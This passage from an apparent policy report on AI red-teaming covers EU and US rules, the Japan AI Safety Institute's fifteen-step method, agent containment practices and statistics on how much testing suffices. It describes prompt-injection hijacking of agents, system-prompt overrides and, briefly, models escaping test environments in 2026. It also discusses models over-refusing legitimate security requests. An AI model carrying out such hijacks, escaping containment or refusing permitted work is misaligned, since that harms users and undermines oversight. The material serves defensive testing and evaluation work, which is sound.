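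This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. Publication discourages vagueness, because customers, journalists and competitors can see it. SB 53 also requires large developers to assess the risks from their internal use of their own models and to send the state summaries of those assessments. It may go further than the EU's Act on that point.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to red-team. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after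 agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

The state laws and the EU code overlap enough for one document to cover much of both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text from a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, draws mainly on the EU code and to a lesser extent on SB 53.

### One release under two sets of rules

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion is about to release a model more capable than any it has sold. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so EU and California law both cover the model, and the developer has signed the code.

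The developer's European obligations begin before it releases the model. It must notify the Commission that the model meets the EU threshold, approve its risk framework within four weeks of that notice, and have the framework ready at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. It must then assess each systemic risk. For biological weapons, the scenario might be a science graduate using the model to plan laboratory work. A team including a virologist and an engineer would question a version of the model with few safeguards, then attack the version that customers will receive. Outside evaluators would run their own tests.

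| | EU, for a signatory of the code | California, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The four named risks and any other systemic risks, with open-ended testing, attacks on safeguards and outside evaluators | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| Document | A report for the AI Office with all relevant results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the access testers had | Summaries for the state of catastrophic risk from internal use; full copies of any published document that the developer redacts |
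| Publish | Summaries of the framework and report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | The framework and, at release, summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |

The developer doesn't need approval from either government before release. The AI Office should receive the full report by the day the model goes on sale. If it thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. Customers could therefore use the model for three weeks before the office sees the detailed test results.

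If the developer had not signed the code, it would still have to conduct and document adversarial testing under Article 55. It could propose a different way of doing so, perhaps without outside evaluators, but would have to persuade the Commission that this was adequate.

Even as a signatory, the developer has many choices. It could assess the biological risk with expert probing, a novice trial or both. It would also decide which attackers to imagine, how many attempts to make, which outside evaluators to use and how much risk to accept. It must justify its choice of evaluators and its accepted level of risk to the AI Office, but California requires it only to describe its approach and follow it.

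## How is a red-team exercise run, step by step?

The Japan AI Safety Institute has written one of the most detailed public guides to running an AI red-team exercise. The guide divides the work into fifteen steps, starting with a proposal to management and ending with a check that the fixes worked. It is for companies that build products around a language model, so developers of frontier models have to adapt it. Version 1.10, from March 2025, was still the latest edition in August 2026, according to the guide's Japanese web page, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024).

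The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes guides to software security, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* in October 2026. The manual describes eight phases and covers models and AI agents as well as applications. The table roughly matches those phases to the Japanese steps, which the institute groups into three processes much like the phases of the ISO/IEC draft.

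| Step | Task | Who leads | Closest OWASP phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide to hold an exercise | Product manager or security department, with senior management's approval | Planning |
| 2 | Find the budget and people | Product manager | Planning |
| 3 | Describe the system; set the scope and schedule | Red team | Planning, reconnaissance |
| 4 | Prepare the test environment | Red team and product manager | Planning |
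| 5 | Agree emergency procedures | Red team | Planning |
| 6 | Write risk scenarios | Attackers, with managers and specialists | Attack surface mapping |
| 7 | Write attack scenarios | Attackers | Attack surface mapping |
| 8 | Attack | Attackers | Exploitation, persistence |
| 9 | Keep records | Attackers | No separate phase |
| 10 | Close accounts and restore defences | Attackers and system staff | No separate phase |
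| 11 | Analyse the results | Attackers | Impact assessment |
| 12 | Write the red team's report | Attackers | Reporting |
| 13 | Write the final report | Product manager | Impact assessment, reporting |
| 14 | Plan and make improvements | Product manager | Remediation |
| 15 | Check that they worked | Product manager and senior management | Remediation |

OWASP devotes a phase to persistence, which in computer security means keeping access after the first break-in. The Japanese guide has no equivalent step. For an assistant that remembers earlier conversations, a persistence test might check whether a false instruction from Monday still affects its answers on Friday.

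### Setting up the exercise

In step 1, the manager responsible for the product, or the security department, writes a proposal that explains why the company needs the exercise, what the team will attack and how much the exercise will cost. In step 2, the manager finds the money, tools and staff, and may hire an outside firm if the company lacks the skills. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends a contract with the firm that protects confidential data, bans subcontracting and states who is liable if an attack causes damage.

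Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025) includes a worked example, for which the institute red-teamed an assistant that a company's staff use in security work. When an employee asks a question, the assistant searches internal documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. The sample final report assigns roles to seventeen people over four months. Eight form the red team, and five of those carry out attacks. The other nine are mostly the product's managers and staff from the security and risk departments.

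In step 3, the red team studies the system it will attack. It collects diagrams and finds out where the model's output goes, what the model reads and what it learns from. A bad answer shown to a person can mislead them, but if another program runs the model's output as commands, a bad answer could shut down a server. An assistant that learns from its users' conversations may also learn from an attacker's. Microsoft's testers make the same point in the first of their eight lessons, which is to understand what the system can do and where people will use it.

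The team must also decide how much the attackers should know about the system's internals. In black-box testing, they have no inside knowledge, like most outsiders. In white-box testing, they have the design documents, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and perhaps the model's internal values. Grey-box testing gives them some of this information. Black-box testing shows more realistically how much work an outsider would need to do. White-box testing usually makes better use of a few weeks of testing, because the attackers can target known defences without having to discover them first. It also suits a threat model that includes a dishonest employee.

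A company that rents its model from a supplier can normally test the model only as a black box. The company can still give its red team full details of its own filters and databases, so a single exercise often mixes black-box and white-box testing. OWASP's reconnaissance phase, in which testers gather information about the target, matters most to a team that starts with little information.

Microsoft's second lesson is to avoid relying too heavily on sophisticated attacks. Researchers with white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, can calculate which small changes to an input would make it fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that real attackers seldom need such calculations, because hand-written prompts and ordinary security flaws often work. A team with white-box access should therefore try simple attacks as well.

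The guide allows attacks on the live system, on a staging copy (a close imitation used for final checks) or in the development environment. Only the live system has exactly the defences that a real attacker would meet. But testing it may slow the service for customers, and if the product learns from its users, the testers' inputs could damage it permanently. A staging copy avoids both problems, though its results may not hold for the live product.

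The institute wants the red team to start analysing risks while the product is still being planned, and to run the first exercise before release. This partly answers the complaint by Majumdar and colleagues that red teams arrive after the important decisions have been made. Reasons to repeat the exercise after release include new attack methods, an updated model or a changed system prompt. Later exercises can be smaller and cover only one component or one kind of attack. Microsoft's testers similarly recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, because they think the work of securing an AI system never ends.

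Attacks can set off many alarms, so in step 4 the red team may ask security staff to suppress some alerts or exclude the tests from their monitoring. This spares the staff a lot of pointless work, but it conflicts with another part of the guide, under which the red team should report whether the system's operators noticed the successful attacks. Operators are unlikely to notice an attack if its alert has been turned off. In a TIBER-EU test of a bank, by contrast, most of the staff don't know that the attack is coming, so the exercise also tests detection.

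In step 5, the team agrees when to stop the exercise, whom to call if something breaks and how to restore the system. It must also be ready for a real attack during the exercise, which staff might mistake for part of the test. If the team finds a critical flaw, it should tell the people responsible immediately, without waiting for the report.

### Why the risks come before the attacks

A risk scenario, which the team writes in step 6, describes what could go wrong, where in the system it could happen and what harm would follow. An attack scenario, from step 7, describes how someone could bring that about, and one risk scenario can have several attack scenarios. For the restaurant chain's cooking assistant, one risk scenario is that a customer with a nut allergy gets an unsafe recipe. An attack scenario for that risk would be a plan to get a nut recipe past the allergy filter, with a starting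 point and a sequence of techniques.

Teams start with risks mainly because nobody can try every possible prompt. A team that began with known jailbreaks would learn which ones worked, but might spend most of its time on failures that hardly matter to this product. Starting with risks also brings in people who know nothing about jailbreaks. In the Japan AI Safety Institute's detailed explanation of the steps, the attackers point out possible weak spots, and data scientists and security staff judge how feasible each attack is and what it would do to the system. Product managers, subject specialists and risk staff then judge the harm to the business and to users.

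A list of attacks would also leave out risks that begin with an honest mistake. In one of the worked example's seven risk scenarios, an administrator accidentally uploads a restricted document, which ordinary users can then read.

Microsoft's testers describe every attack in five parts: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. For the out-of-date video tool, these were the video application, a malicious user, the upload of a doctored file, the old version of the tool and access to internal resources. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start with the impact and work backwards to the ways someone might cause it, because this makes findings more likely to concern real risks. OWASP's *AI security testing*, an online guide, also has testers identify threats before they design attack scenarios.

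To choose among the risks, the Japanese team scores each one from 1 to 3 for impact and for feasibility, then adds the two scores. A total of 5 or 6 is high and calls for action on the current system. A total of 3 or 4 is medium, and the company can wait to act until it next replaces the system. A total of 2 requires no action. The table gives the ratings from the worked example before any attacks took place.

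| What could go wrong | Impact | Feasibility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious prompt makes the assistant leak secrets or misbehave | High | High | Attack |
| False material in the document store distorts the answers | High | Medium | Attack |
| Someone overloads the assistant, which stops it or runs up costs | High | Medium to high | Attack |
| The assistant gives harmful or discriminatory answers | Medium | Medium | Attack |
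| Users see documents through the assistant that they have no right to open | High | Low | Leave out |
| An administrator uploads a restricted document by mistake, and users see it | High | High | Attack |
| Garbled input makes the output unstable | Medium | Medium | Attack |

For each risk, the team wrote three attack scenarios, one for each point where a defence might fail: the checks on inputs, the model itself and the checks on outputs. Engineers can then see from a finding which defence to repair. The team left out the fifth scenario because the test environment did not manage access rights to documents, so an attacker had none to get round. Before attacking, the team also drops any scenario that would raise legal or ethical problems, but the guide calls for serious risks to appear in the report even if nobody tested them.

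### Carrying out the attacks

Step 8 has three stages. The team first tries many ready-made prompts on the model to learn which kinds of attack it is weak against. It then adapts the promising prompts to the attack scenarios and writes a procedure that someone else could repeat. Finally, it runs these procedures against the whole system to see whether a bad answer leads to real harm. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends the first stage because many attack scenarios rely on the same techniques, and testing each scenario from scratch would repeat much of the work.

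Different stages suit different tools. Automated tools replay known attacks from a database quickly and consistently, but they miss weaknesses specific to one product. Human testers can change direction after an unexpected answer, as an attacker would, but their results vary from tester to tester. AI agents fall somewhere in between, since they write new attacks for a goal set by a person. In early 2025, the institute found that agents sometimes discover routes that experts had not considered, but that they need careful instructions. Newer models probably need less help.

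In the worked example, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute, the team tried about 10,000 automated prompts on the model alone and then 100 manual procedures on the complete assistant. The team had prepared 61 of these procedures in advance, and it changed 12 and added 27 during the exercise. Four of the prepared procedures (about 7 percent), one of the changed ones (8 percent) and two of the new ones (7 percent) succeeded or may have succeeded, so improvising was about as efficient as planning. A team that had kept strictly to its plan would have missed three of these seven, including the only sign that the assistant might reveal its system prompt. These results come from one fairly well-defended system, and the institute notes that it did not confirm every success.

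During planning, the team should decide how thoroughly to confirm that an attack works. It can show that the attack might work, collect evidence that it probably would, or carry it out in full. For a flaw that could delete a company's database, evidence is usually enough. In other cases, engineers may not believe the finding until they see the damage on a copy of the system.

In step 9, the attackers save all their inputs and take screenshots of successful attacks. These records let engineers repeat an attack after a fix to see whether it still works. In step 10, the attackers announce that they have finished, and the system's staff delete the temporary accounts and turn the defences back on. If the staff forget, the exercise leaves the product less secure than before.

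### From a misfiled document to a repair

The scenario about the administrator's mistake shows how the last five steps work. Before the exercise, the institute put a confidential document in the assistant's store, as if an administrator had misfiled it. The exercise could therefore test what happens after such a mistake, but not how often administrators make it.

Two of the attacks written for this scenario got confidential material out of the assistant. A third, written for the scenario about false material in the store, could help an attacker discover that the store held a confidential document. The team grouped these three under one weakness: the assistant treated documents marked confidential like any others. It grouped the remaining four under two more weaknesses, one that let users override the system prompt and one that might reveal it. Grouping matters because an engineer who received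 seven separate findings might write a patch for each one.

The guide uses two reports to separate the facts from the business judgement. The attackers first write a report on what they did and found, and other departments check it for errors. The product manager then writes the final report, which covers the likely damage and possible repairs. The attackers' report provides a separate record of the findings, which is useful if the manager is under pressure to play them down.

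The final report rates the confidential-document weakness as medium for both impact and feasibility, a total of 4, so the company could repair the weakness now or wait until it next replaced the assistant. That seems lenient, since the team had rated both as high before the attacks and the institute's scale lists direct leakage of confidential information as a high impact. The sample report gives no reason for the change. It also rates the chance of overriding the system prompt as low, although the team had just overridden it. Companies that use a scoring table should ask for a written reason whenever a score falls after a successful attack, because the table makes ratings look consistent even when they aren't.

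The proposed repairs are better than the ratings because they don't depend on the wording of the attacks. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests searching every document for confidentiality markings before it enters the store, including text that software has extracted from scanned pages. It also suggests checking each user's right to see a document and setting different levels of access for more sensitive ones. The search would miss a secret document that nobody had marked, but the access check could still stop the wrong person from reading it.

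In step 14, the company decides which repairs to make first, and in step 15, it checks whether they work, attacking again if necessary. Here, the second exercise should add a scenario that the team left out of the first because the test environment did not manage access rights. Once the company introduces access rights, users may find ways to see documents they have no right to see.

### When the model has no single use

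A frontier developer can follow the same fifteen steps, but many of the decisions depend on knowing who will use the product and what for. In the worked example, the company needed only a low standard of fairness because its own staff used the assistant to look up internal information. It also gave little weight to some harmful answers because employees would review the text before any customer saw it. The developer of a general-purpose model can't rely on either argument, since one customer may use it to screen job applicants and another may send the model's answers to the public without reviewing them.

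Business impact is a poor guide to severe harm. The Japan AI Safety Institute illustrates the cost of a successful attack with lost sales, a falling share price and shareholder lawsuits, but if a model helped somebody make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have no connection with the developer. The developer therefore has to start from what the model can do and what severe harm could follow, as the EU code does with its four named risks.

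The scoring table also works badly for rare disasters. An attack with a catastrophic impact that only a few experts could carry out would score 3 for impact and 1 for feasibility. A minor fault that anyone could trigger would get the same total of 4, and in both cases the developer could wait until the next model to act. The institute presents the table only as an example. A frontier developer would need a rule that some impacts require action however difficult the attack is.

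The scope has to specify which versions of the model will be tested, because testers may need one with few safeguards as well as the one customers will receive. Ahmad and colleagues describe giving testers different versions at different stages, since testing an early version can reveal new capabilities and testing a late one shows whether the safeguards work. The two versions need separate reports, because a dangerous answer from the early one may be weak evidence of how the released product behaves.

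The timing of the exercise matters more if the developer plans to publish the model for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter after release or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't fix their copies or take them back, so it can use the results of later testing only to warn users and inform the next version.

Repairs are also harder. The company in the worked example could change its document store without changing the model. A frontier developer may have to train the model further, which can change its behaviour in unrelated tasks, so the developer needs to repeat earlier tests as well as the failed one. Companies that build on the model then have to test their own products, because the developer never saw their tools, data or filters.

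Many of those products are now agents. The Japan AI Safety Institute updated its companion guide on what to evaluate, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2024), in July 2026 because of the spread of AI agents. For an agent, step 3 has to include every tool and account the model can use, and step 9 has to record the model's actions as well as its answers.

### How exercises go wrong

An unclear scope can lead readers to think that a team tested something it didn't. In the worked example, the company wanted strong protection against false information, because staff would use the answers in their work for customers. The team attacked the assistant using false documents, but didn't check whether its ordinary answers were true. The Japan AI Safety Institute admits this in the last pages of the sample report and tells users to check for invented facts. A manager who saw only that the exercise had covered "misinformation"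 could easily assume that someone had already checked for them.

Automated scoring causes different errors. A team can't read 10,000 answers carefully, so a program usually scores which attacks succeeded. If it wrongly marked 1 percent of 10,000 harmless answers as successes, it would produce 100 false findings, which could outnumber the real ones. The institute warns that automated scans include many false positives and wants experts to check the candidates by hand. The experts would still miss any harmful answer the program fails to flag, because they see only the flagged ones. Reading a random sample of the attacks marked as failures would give some idea of how often this happens.

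A finding is also of little use if nobody can reproduce it. An attack that worked in the test may fail later because the model's outputs vary randomly or because the supplier has updated the model. Engineers who retry it once and see it fail may close the case, even though it would work again on the tenth attempt. The full logs and repeated attempts that the guide asks for make this less likely, though the number of repeats needed is disputed.

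Some repairs stop only the prompt that appeared in the report. The customer in the restaurant chain example got the sauce recipe through a bedtime story. If engineers block requests for bedtime stories, the next customer can ask for a poem, but engineers who only repeat the original attack will wrongly conclude that they have solved the problem. It would be much safer to keep the recipe out of the documents the assistant can read. If a company can't remove the information, the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends several layers of defence, such as an input filter, further training of the model and an output filter, though it says even these give no guarantee. The team that checks a repair should therefore write new versions of the attack, preferably before it sees how the engineers fixed the flaw.

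### Tests that reach outsiders

An exercise can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies left their test environments and reached real organisations. The incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models led the European Commission to request information.

Under the Japanese guide, the red team should warn everyone whose systems the attack scenarios might affect and follow the terms of any outside service. Advance warning works when people choose the targets, but an agent that chooses its own next action may reach an organisation the team did not know to warn.

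*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's rules or security measures. An incident can count even if no outsider is harmed. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The agencies want organisations to set criteria for both.

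The first practice covers the test environment. Developers should give an agent only the access it needs for the task and tell it clearly what is out of bounds. Where possible, they should discard the infrastructure after each test and limit the agent's network access to a list of approved destinations. They should route any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway and have a way to stop the agent quickly. They should also assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Even ordinary configuration errors therefore deserve more care, because the model may find them before the staff do.

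NIST, NSA and CISA also want developers to red-team the containment, using both people and AI, before relying on it. AI should do this only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. Developers would therefore need to run another exercise before the one in the Japanese guide, with testers attacking the environment instead of the model.

Under the second practice, companies should rehearse their response to an incident and give outsiders a way to report one, because the affected organisation may notice it first. The remaining practices cover monitoring, evidence, shutting an agent down, and contact with those affected, the government and the public. One is to verify and strengthen containment before any agent resumes work. A red team could add all these practices to the emergency procedures in step 5.

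These practices fit poorly with the Japanese guide's advice to suppress alerts during an exercise. That advice is reasonable for a team typing prompts into an office assistant. But with an agent that can act by itself, alerts may be the only sign that the test has exceeded its limits, so a developer should label the expected alerts and keep monitoring on.

The definition of a control incident leaves a gap for red teams. If an agent acts on a prompt injection, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. A tester might plant a harmless-looking instruction that makes an agent message a real customer. This would affect the customer as much as an unprompted message, so a company's own reporting rules should cover both.

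Strict containment can also make a test less realistic. The EU code calls for testing a model as customers are likely to use it, which for many agents includes web access, while the US agencies want as little access as the task allows. A developer can often satisfy both by building copies of the websites and services the agent would use. The copies take time to build and will lack some of what the agent would encounter in real use, but a developer can add approved outside connections one at a time as the containment proves reliable.

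## How much testing is enough?

None of the main guidelines on AI red-teaming appears to set a minimum number of attempts, so a developer could make 50 or 50,000 and say either way that it had followed most of the guidance. The EU code comes closest to a general minimum, since its signatories must test for four named risks and it gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. Singapore's drafters have ruled out specifying a number of prompts, and the Japan AI Safety Institute lets each team decide how often to repeat an attack. NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks. These documents also don't appear to require a fixed list of attack types or languages.

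### Breadth, effort and attacker strength

People who ask for "more testing" may want more breadth, more effort or stronger attackers. Breadth is the range of harms, attacks, languages and settings that a team tests. Effort is how hard the team tests each one, measured in attempts, hours or computing power. Attacker strength is the attackers' skill, knowledge and access. With the restaurant chain's cooking assistant, asking for the sauce recipe in 40 languages adds breadth, and asking 1,000 times in English adds effort. Hiring someone who has broken similar assistants, and showing them the system prompt, adds attacker strength.

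Total hours can hide these differences. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a non-profit that studies risks from frontier AI, gives figures for several early exercises. OpenAI hired 50 experts to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, or 500 to 2,000 hours in total. At DEF CON in 2023, about 2,200 people had 50 minutes each, or roughly 1,800 hours if everyone used one full session. The totals are similar, but OpenAI chose specialists to test one model, while DEF CON let any visitor take part. Anthropic's biosecurity experts spent only a little over 150 hours on its model Claude, all on a single risk.

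Effort also includes the computing power that testers let the model use. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable an agent appears and how hard a task it can solve. A developer that tests with a low limit may conclude that a model can't carry out a cyberattack when a customer who uses more computing power could get it to do so.

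### What a run of failures proves

Suppose each try of an attack succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If a filter stops 99 percent of attacks, p is 1 percent, and an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting past it at least once. An attacker could probably get past such a filter in an afternoon.

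A red team that has tried n times without success has the reverse problem of working out how large p could still be. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This value is the 95 percent upper bound on p. When n is large, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

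After 300 failed tries, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once 63 percent of the time. The table applies the same calculation to other numbers of tries. Its last column gives the total number of tries if a team divides its work into 576 separate combinations, for reasons explained below.

| Failed tries, no successes | Success rate could still be | Attacker's chance in 100 tries at that rate | Tries needed for 576 combinations |
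|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Over 99.9% | 17,280 |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | 172,800 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 1,728,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 17,280,000 |

A team that wants to rule out a rare success therefore needs far more tries than an attacker does. The right number depends on the possible harm. If the worst outcome is a leaked sauce recipe, 300 tries may be plenty. If a single success could help someone make a pathogen, even 30,000 tries would leave a risk that many people would find too high, especially when thousands of users can each try.

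### A coverage grid

Suppose a developer plans to test eight harms, six types of attack, four languages and three settings, such as a plain chat window, a chat with uploaded documents, and an agent with tools. That makes 8 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 576 combinations, and trying each one 300 times takes 172,800 attempts. At one minute per attempt, a person would need 2,880 hours. Software can make the attempts much faster, but somebody still has to check that it scores the answers correctly.

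Making fewer tries saves time but leaves some combinations untested. If the team made only 300 tries and spread them at random over the whole grid, any given cell would have a 59 percent chance of going untested. The team could then miss a combination in which the attack worked every time.

Even results from the full grid would be somewhat falsely reassuring. If the true success rate were 1 percent in every cell, about 28 of the 576 cells would still show no successes after 300 tries each, just by chance. A manager who read the results cell by cell might wrongly conclude that the safeguards were perfect in those 28.

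The grid also depends on the choices of whoever draws it. Adding a fifth language would mean another 43,200 tries, so a team short of time has a reason to leave it out. No cell covers an attacker who switches language mid-conversation. A sensible team would merge cells where the model seems to behave alike and put most of its tries where the harm is worst, but then its coverage depends on judgement, which is harder to write into a rule.

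### Attackers who learn from each attempt

Both formulas assume that p stays the same from one try to the next. Real attackers study their failed attempts and change the attack. They also copy each other, so once someone posts a working jailbreak online, the next person's chance of success may be close to 100 percent.

Adapting attacks to a model can make them much more successful. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests by the American and British governments on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The testers used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated offices, banks and travel services in which an agent does a job for its user and comes across hidden instructions to do something else. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11 percent of the time. The testers then used some of the office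 tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the testers hadn't adapted them to those environments.

A developer that had relied on the existing attacks would have underestimated the problem by a factor of seven. Repeating those attacks would only have made the 11 percent estimate more precise. The model is long out of date, and its rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the rate jumped because attackers choose their methods after seeing the defence, and they still do.

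In the same tests, repeated attempts raised the success rate less than the formula would suggest. CAISI took five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate was 57 percent for a single try and 80 percent for at least one success in 25 tries. If each try had independently had a 57 percent chance of success, at least one success in 25 would have been practically certain.

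This is probably because the average mixed easy cases with nearly impossible ones. Suppose an attack works every time in 40 cases out of 100, about 42 percent of the time in another 40, and never in the last 20. One try would succeed in about 57 percent of cases, while 25 tries would succeed at least once in about 80 percent. Repeating an attack finds flaws that appear only sometimes, but doesn't help in cases where that attack never works. A team with 25 tries left may therefore learn more from trying five different attacks five times each than from repeating one attack 25 times.

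### What 271,588 attempts found

Gray Swan's public competition on hijacking AI agents let participants adapt in this way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Gray Swan, the American and British institutes and several developers, analysed the results. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 different attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

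Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent a routine job, such as checking email or reviewing code, and let the player write part of something the agent would read. To win, a player usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it in its final message to the user. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the message. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

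Those rates depend heavily on the definition of success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of cases but hid it well enough to count as a success in only about half of them. Counting the action alone would nearly double its success rate. A guideline that set a maximum success rate without defining success would leave the definition to the developer.

Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, and players showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. If the rule had been to continue until new successes stopped, the competition would have run longer than its three weeks. But many of the counted successes were variations on the same attack, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A red team deciding when to stop would do better to count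 distinct weaknesses than successful prompts.

For some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate rose somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that players had found an effective approach and begun to reuse it. A team that stopped after 3,000 attempts would have missed this increase. The testers' skill also mattered, and a small group of players contributed disproportionately. The researchers found five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios, and in four of them every attack came from a single person. Recruiting one of the people behind these four might have added more than hiring ten more average testers.

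The competition was in some ways easier than a real attack. Players could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers asked developers to turn off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The competition was also harder in some ways, because players couldn't respond to the agent and continue, and the organisers judged each attack on a single run. When they later reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed, so some failed attacks would presumably have worked on a second run.

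All 13 models are now old by the field's standards. Gray Swan has repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has also set up a three-week bug bounty against agents in the software that customers use, which should show whether the rates stay low when the developers' own filters are on.

### The case for a common minimum

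A minimum number of attempts would make results easier to compare. Suppose two developers' models have the same flaw, which an attack exposes once in 1,000 tries. A developer that makes 50 attempts has about a 5 percent chance of finding it, and one that makes 5,000 has a 99 percent chance. Without a common minimum, the first developer will usually report fewer flaws, even though its model is no safer.

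Companies have a reason to test as little as they can. Testing costs money and delays the release, and any flaw it finds may add further expense and delay. A company that wants to be thorough has to compete with others that aren't. A minimum amount of testing required of every company would reduce that disadvantage and partly answer the charge that red-teaming is security theatre.

Testing models on the same prompts can reveal large differences between them. In September 2026, Scale, which sells red-teaming to AI developers and governments, gave six models the same 1,849 prompts, all written by people to get help with cyberattacks. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that the worst, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), gave harmful and usable answers to 44 percent of them. Every closed frontier model stayed under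 16 percent, and the two best stayed under 1 percent. A customer choosing between the six could learn much more from these results than from six reports on six different tests.

The test was broad but not very deep. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate, which makes 160 combinations, or about 12 prompts for each if Scale spread them evenly. A model that gave no harmful answer to 12 prompts could still fail on about a fifth of similar ones. Every test also ended after a single reply, even though Oathout and colleagues warn that attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces and recommend testing the model as an agent that writes and runs code. An AI model judged the answers, so the percentages also depend on its judgement. Scale sells red-teaming, so it benefits when customers believe they need more of it.

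Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, which is its most useful point for anyone writing a minimum standard. Most people who ask a model about network security are developers, students or defenders, and security teams use the same scanning tools as attackers. Scale's graders therefore score what the user asked for separately from how much the answer would help an attacker. They also write four versions of a request on the same topic to check that the model becomes more careful as the request becomes more dangerous. A standard that counted only harmful answers would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. Developers could then pass by making their models less useful, and attackers would move to an open-weight model.

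### Why fixed tests go stale

The main objection to a common minimum is that it would soon test for the wrong harms. Bullwinkel and colleagues make a similar complaint about benchmarks, which they say miss new harms. A list of required tests written in 2023 would have included little about agents that delete files or spend their users' money.

The competition also shows that a list of real, successful attacks can mislead. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the winning attacks on all the models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would therefore have earned a perfect score if those attacks had been the minimum test, yet players had beaten it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. The quality of a list thus depends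 on how strong a model the attackers practised on, and the strongest model changes every few months.

A minimum number of testing hours also goes out of date. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that gets around a model's safety rules in general, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. A competent team that stopped at a one-hour minimum would have found a jailbreak in the older model and passed the newer one. The institute's testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

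Developers would also train their models for the listed prompts. If a law named 500, a company could train its model to refuse those and change little else. Keeping the prompts secret or replacing them regularly makes this harder. Gray Swan does both to some extent. It publishes only a few of the winning attacks, shares the rest with developers and government institutes, and plans new scenarios for each round. When the scenarios change, results from different rounds aren't comparable unless someone also runs the new test on the old models.

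These objections are strong against a fixed list of prompts but much weaker against a minimum for resources. Ee and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2024, asking NIST to set minimum standards for the time, money and computing power that developers give outside testers. They wanted guidelines to specify the outcomes to look for but leave the methods open, because rigid methods soon become obsolete. Testers guaranteed time to develop new attacks against the specific model would have reached the 81 percent in CAISI's tests, rather than the 11 percent they would have found by running only the best-known attacks.

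A company can meet a resource minimum and still use the required hours badly. A regulator can easily check that eight people worked for a month, but has to know the subject to tell whether they were any good. A shared test that is kept up to date seems worth having for comparing products, despite its faults, but it should not decide by itself whether a model is safe enough to release.

### Simulating a well-resourced attacker

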